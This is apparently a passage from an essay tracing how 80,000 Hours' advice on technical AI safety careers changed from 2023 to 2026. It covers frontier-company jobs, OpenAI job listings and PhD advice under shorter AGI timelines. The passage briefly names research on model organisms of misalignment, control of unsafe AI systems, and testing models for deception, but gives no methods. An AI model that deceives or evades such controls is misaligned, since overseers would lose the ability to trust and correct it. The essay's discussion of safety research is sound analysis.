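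80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In a note, Hilton gave a 90% range of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents and said the figure was very difficult to estimate and rested on several assumptions. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as safety research. Leike put his own team at about 20 people, but said OpenAI had more than 100 working on alignment if one counted everyone who trained models with human feedback. Even the top of Hilton's range would be small for a field that 80,000 Hours considered so important, so the uncertainty doesn't undermine the argument that the field is neglected.

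80,000 Hours had also changed its view of what the field lacked. In 2023 it still saw a strong need for researchers and engineers, but now warned that a shortage of managers made jobs hard to get. It gave no evidence for this in the review, though Olsson had described much the same problem at Google Brain in 2018, and Leike was trying to hire research managers for OpenAI. Leike thought that research and management skill might even be negatively correlated.

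If managers were the bottleneck, people who could lead a team were more valuable than the short review implied, which strengthens the case for training as a research lead. It is a weaker argument for doing a PhD, because 80,000 Hours described a PhD as years of working alone with little supervision, and that is poor practice for managing other people.

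## From 2024 to 2026: a lower rank, new organisations, the same PhD advice

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved technical AI safety research from first to second place in its list of career paths. AI governance and policy, which covers how governments and companies control the development and use of AI, took first place. 80,000 Hours gave nine reasons for the change in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*.

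Four of the reasons were about governance alone. Experts had become more excited about "technical AI governance", which means using technical expertise to shape policy, for example on how to test models for dangerous capabilities. Governance staff inside the main AI organisations had turned out to have important roles. The number of governance jobs had grown especially fast, and governments seemed readier to act. The industry was pushing back against policies meant to reduce risk, so those policies might need more advocates.

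The other five also had some bearing on technical research:

- Many people with technical talent and good track records were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there.
- Governance was still a less developed field than technical research.
- Good governance would help against other risks as well as misalignment, including catastrophic misuse, stable totalitarianism and the suffering of digital minds. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that these made up most of the danger.
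- As competition between companies intensified, strategic decisions about AI development might be necessary to give researchers more time for technical safety work.
- Even if researchers found ways to prevent misalignment, it would probably take policy to make companies use them consistently.

None of these reasons implies that technical research had become less useful. 80,000 Hours still called it "extremely valuable" and expected it to be the best option for many people who suited it. The last two reasons count partly in its favour, because extra time helps only if researchers use it, and companies can't adopt safety techniques that nobody has developed. The reason about other risks weakens the case for technical research most. If misalignment accounts for less than half of the danger, solving it completely would still leave most of the danger in place, although some technical researchers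 also work on misuse. The career choices of technical people are weaker evidence, since 80,000 Hours gave no numbers and some of those people may simply have followed the new jobs.

80,000 Hours did not mention the change of rank in the August 2026 text of the review. It did write there that technical AI safety could be "among the highest-impact career paths" it had identified, a sentence that is not in the Forum copy of the 2023 rewrite. This would suit a path in second place, but the sentence may be older, because 80,000 Hours edited the Forum copy and may have cut it.

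### Whether to work at a frontier AI company

In the same announcement, 80,000 Hours presented a new version of its separate article on working at frontier AI companies. In the rewrite, it had pointed readers to that article if they worried about doing harm. Hilton wrote the original in June 2023, and the overall recommendation is still "it's complicated".

In the 2023 version, 80,000 Hours argued that a careful company at the frontier could help prevent a catastrophe by studying the most advanced systems, warning others of dangers, setting an example on security and lobbying for helpful laws. Its employees would gain excellent career capital, and some of them, such as safety researchers and information security staff, would mainly be reducing risk. On the other hand, faster progress in capabilities would probably leave society less time to prepare, and employees might come to care less about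 safety just because their colleagues did.

Hilton nevertheless thought that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm. He noted that safety and capabilities research were hard to tell apart, and that fast progress by careful companies might keep less careful ones out. He also described a "hardware overhang". If AI research slows while computing power keeps growing, researchers may later be able to use all that power at once. Progress would then be faster when it was most dangerous, leaving less time to study systems that resembled the dangerous ones.

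80,000 Hours had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should be open to jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. 80,000 Hours had chosen people it knew to have a range of views, so the replies are useful for their arguments but not for estimating how common each view was. 80,000 Hours also didn't recommend one company over another. When a Forum reader asked which to choose, the author replied that he had no confident view, though he thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to take existential risk more seriously than others.

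80,000 Hours decided to revise the article in May 2024. When 80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler (2024) posted *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* to the Forum that August, they explained that events over the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about jobs at frontier AI companies. It also wanted to explain why it still thought some people should take them.

The events they described mostly happened at OpenAI. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in autumn 2023 for alleged dishonesty, but he returned after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024, senior members of the Superalignment team resigned over a lack of support. One of them was Leike, who had recruited for the team on the 80,000 Hours podcast less than a year earlier. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not deliver it, and it dissolved the team after the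 resignations. OpenAI had also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, but stopped after a public outcry.

The new version was more cautious. In 2023, 80,000 Hours had listed the chance to shape a company's approach to safety as an advantage of these jobs. It now wrote that this probably shouldn't be a big reason to take one, though it could be a bonus. It thought the "overwhelming majority" of jobs at these companies probably sped up progress towards transformative AI. In 2023 it had warned mainly against work on training large models more efficiently, marketing, commercialisation and fundraising. In 2024 it recommended that readers avoid product design, sales, human resources, operations and nearly everything else outside safety, security and some governance work, unless they had great trust in the company's leadership.

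80,000 Hours also rejected the argument that taking a harmful job makes no difference because someone else would do it. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent. A Forum commenter, JackM, replied that a safety-conscious employee might cooperate more with the safety team or raise concerns with managers. This is possible, but it relies on internal influence, which 80,000 Hours no longer considered a good main reason to join.

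A related argument is that people can do capabilities work for a while to build career capital, as Leike had recommended. 80,000 Hours quoted an anonymous expert who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021. One more person would increase that number by only 1/6,000, while the experience might make them much more useful to safety later. But an engineer at a frontier company probably does more to advance capabilities than the average conference author, so the fraction understates the harm. 80,000 Hours' own concern was that people could use the argument to justify unethical actions. It advised readers to try hard to build career capital elsewhere, but did not rule out capabilities jobs.

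The revision also addressed Remmelt's objection that safety research helps companies commercialise their models. 80,000 Hours accepted that training models with human feedback had made them easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. It guessed that much alignment research still reduced risk overall, but gave no estimate.

In the comments, Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that projects should be judged by how much they advance capabilities relative to safety. He wrote that honest models are more useful to customers, but that it would be silly for nobody to work on preventing deception. Another commenter, Yonatan Cale, thought researchers could avoid the problem by keeping their results from the companies. Nanda replied that the companies had to use the research for it to matter. He seems right about techniques that only a model's developers can apply. Cale's proposal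 is more realistic for research meant to help governments or outside evaluators.

Cale also quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and had criticised this advice on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Mowshowitz didn't object to people taking jobs in genuine safety work, but thought that building more capable models at OpenAI or DeepMind for the sake of career capital was "indefensible and insane". After the revision, 80,000 Hours agreed with him about most jobs. They still differ over exceptions. One commenter worried that readers would too easily assume they were the exception, and suggested telling perhaps 95% of the people who could get these jobs not to take them.

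80,000 Hours was also more willing to compare companies. Meta did not acknowledge catastrophic risks, and 80,000 Hours preferred companies that did. It cited AI Lab Watch, a website that scored Anthropic highest on safety, followed by OpenAI, then DeepMind. In a note, it disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, whose work it recommended, had co-founded its largest funder and was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a reason to check its relatively favourable account of Anthropic against other sources, although the safety scores came from outside 80,000 Hours.

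By September 2026, 80,000 Hours had added links to newer essays and interviews and a note on OpenAI's legal struggle to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but the list of leading companies still began "As of summer 2024".

### Advertising jobs at OpenAI

While revising the article, 80,000 Hours also had to decide which OpenAI jobs to advertise. On 3 July 2024, the Forum user Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that it should advertise none. He cited the broken promise to the Superalignment team, the agreements that silenced former staff, and reports that Altman had misled OpenAI's board. He accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need unusual skill and a clear plan, and that a job board could not select for either.

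Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied the same day. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise existential safety. About a month earlier, 80,000 Hours had stopped listing OpenAI jobs that were only loosely related to safety, leaving only information security and direct safety work. Barnes thought that security staff did good even at a reckless company, because the world was safer if its models did not leak. He added that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. The short review had set similar limits on OpenAI roles without giving a reason, and 80,000 Hours had dropped them from the 2023 rewrite.

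Raemon was willing to leave the security jobs aside, and the disagreement narrowed to how an outsider could tell whether a job advertised as safety work really was. He thought there was a 60% chance that one advertised "alignment" post was mostly capabilities work. Barnes relied on the teams' descriptions of their goals, which he did not expect to be straightforward lies. He said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it changed its goals to emphasise safety less. Raemon answered that OpenAI's broken promises made its descriptions poor evidence.

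Barnes's test is reasonable but slow. Someone could take a job on his recommendation and spend a year in it before 80,000 Hours learned that the team was not doing what it had promised. Job descriptions could also mislead. In a separate exchange, a critic reported that 80,000 Hours had removed a software engineering job he had flagged, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had suggested.

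Another commenter on Raemon's post questioned whether advertising the jobs was useful, even if the jobs were good. The commenter argued that OpenAI is so well known that anyone able to do important safety work there would probably find the vacancy without the job board. The listing would mainly affect people who were undecided, and it might persuade them by seeming to endorse the job. Barnes changed the board's disclaimers after the discussion, but 80,000 Hours kept listing the jobs.

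Critics have since complained more broadly that 80,000 Hours taught people who care about AI safety to see a job at an AI company as the natural goal. One critic described the community as a talent programme for Anthropic. Koehler, answering a similar concern on the Forum, called it a good worry that staff discussed a lot, and referred to the article. She said 80,000 Hours had looked for harm in its user survey and found far fewer reports of it than of benefits, but acknowledged that people who answer such surveys are not typical. A user survey would also miss the harm that concerns the critics most, because the people affected by faster AI development are mostly not users.

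*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a Forum post about the same choice but not aimed specifically at 80,000 Hours, gives another argument against even the safety jobs. A researcher who makes an important discovery at a company may be bound by an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

### What 80,000 Hours edited in the review

The career review changed much less than the article on AI companies. 80,000 Hours mostly updated names and added links, without explaining the edits. Outside events give rough dates for some of them.

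| Subject | 2023 rewrite | August 2026 text | Clue to the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading of the list of employers | "Recommended organisations" | "Key organisations" | None |
| OpenAI | A safety team and a governance team, with a mention of Leike's blog | A preparedness team and a governance team | Leike left in May 2024 |
| Anthropic | "An AI safety company" | "A safety-focused AI company" | None |
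| Future of Humanity Institute | Listed | Absent | It closed in April 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Absent | Listed | It took this name in February 2025 |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Absent | Listed | None |
| Number of technical researchers | About 300, as a current figure | About 300, as an estimate from 2022 | None |

Many of these edits could date from the August 2024 update that 80,000 Hours records in its archive. But it must have edited the page again later, because a note uses the name Coefficient Giving, which its funder adopted in November 2025.

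The change from "recommended" to "key" fits Barnes's position that listing an employer is not an endorsement, and the new description of Anthropic makes clearer that it is an AI company first. Both changes probably reflect the greater caution of 2024, though 80,000 Hours did not say so. It evidently knew that its figure for the number of researchers was old, and dated it instead of replacing it. It still described the field as highly neglected.

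80,000 Hours also added two kinds of research to its 2023 list of approaches. One is the study of "model organisms of misalignment", AI models that researchers give dangerous traits in order to study them. The other is control, which means preventing AI systems from causing harm even if they are unsafe. Unlike most of the list, control does not depend on first making the system trustworthy. 80,000 Hours gave it one general sentence and a link to Redwood Research, without describing any methods or the skills it requires.

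Some smaller edits favoured empirical research. In 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains newcomers, for both empirical and theoretical work. It wrote that "some" of the mentors focused on empirical work. By August 2026, it wrote that the mentors "primarily" did empirical work, and it no longer suggested the programme in its section on theory. It had also added a recommendation for ARENA, a course in empirical safety research and engineering, but nothing comparable for newcomers to theory.

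In the August 2026 review, 80,000 Hours had still not brought its advice on where to learn into line with its article on AI companies. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three places to learn empirical research, and leading AI companies as probably the best places to become a good machine learning engineer. In the article, it recommended avoiding most engineering jobs at those companies and suggested building skills at AI firms that do not push the frontier forward. The review links to the article and warns about harm, but a reader who did not follow the link would miss how restrictive the advice had become.

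80,000 Hours also kept its warning that a shortage of managers made jobs hard to get. In a Forum reply collected in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes used this shortage to explain why good applicants struggled even though organisations said they needed people. He added that applicants with excellent credentials often lacked the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a job required.

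### The same PhD advice, with less time

80,000 Hours barely changed its PhD advice. The only real difference is a slightly milder warning about AI safety internships. In 2023 it said they could make it harder to publish and find good mentors, and it now says they "sometimes" have these disadvantages. The August 2026 text still includes the claim that the PhD decision doesn't depend much on timelines, and the estimate that AI could plausibly transform society "by the end of the 2030s".

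Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours had started to write about much earlier dates. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Niel Bowerman, 2025), posted on the Forum on 20 March 2025, said that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. Because of this, and because few people were working on the risks, 80,000 Hours would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go safely. The version on its own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), gives the date as "within the next decade", which could mean as late as 2035. It is unclear why the two differ. Todd also published a review of expert forecasts that year, *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

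These statements are technically compatible with the PhD section, because something that could plausibly happen by 2030 could also plausibly happen by the end of the 2030s, and AGI might take some years to transform society. But the two dates have very different implications for a student. Someone who starts a four-to-six-year PhD in autumn 2026 will finish between 2030 and 2032. Someone who first needs a year or two as a research assistant will finish between 2031 and 2034. If AGI arrives by 2030, it could come before either of them graduates.

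A PhD could still be the right choice, since the date is plausible rather than a best guess and AGI may come later. But the argument that personal fit outweighs delay is much harder to accept with four or five years left than it was on the longer timelines of 2023. 80,000 Hours should have either defended that argument again in the review or changed its advice, but it did neither.

80,000 Hours may not have returned to the section. In the 2025 announcement, it promised to keep existing content online while it focused on new work, and the review's old salary figures and references to GPT-4 also suggest that nobody had rewritten the whole page. Alternatively, 80,000 Hours may have reconsidered the argument and still agreed with it.

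80,000 Hours' newer material is more urgent. *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page accompanying a video about OpenAI, tells employees of frontier AI companies that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in response. Jade Leung, who had led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential report on how AI might develop. Leung and Kokotajlo had their influence after leaving, so they are better examples of what people can do with experience from a frontier company than of how to change one from inside.
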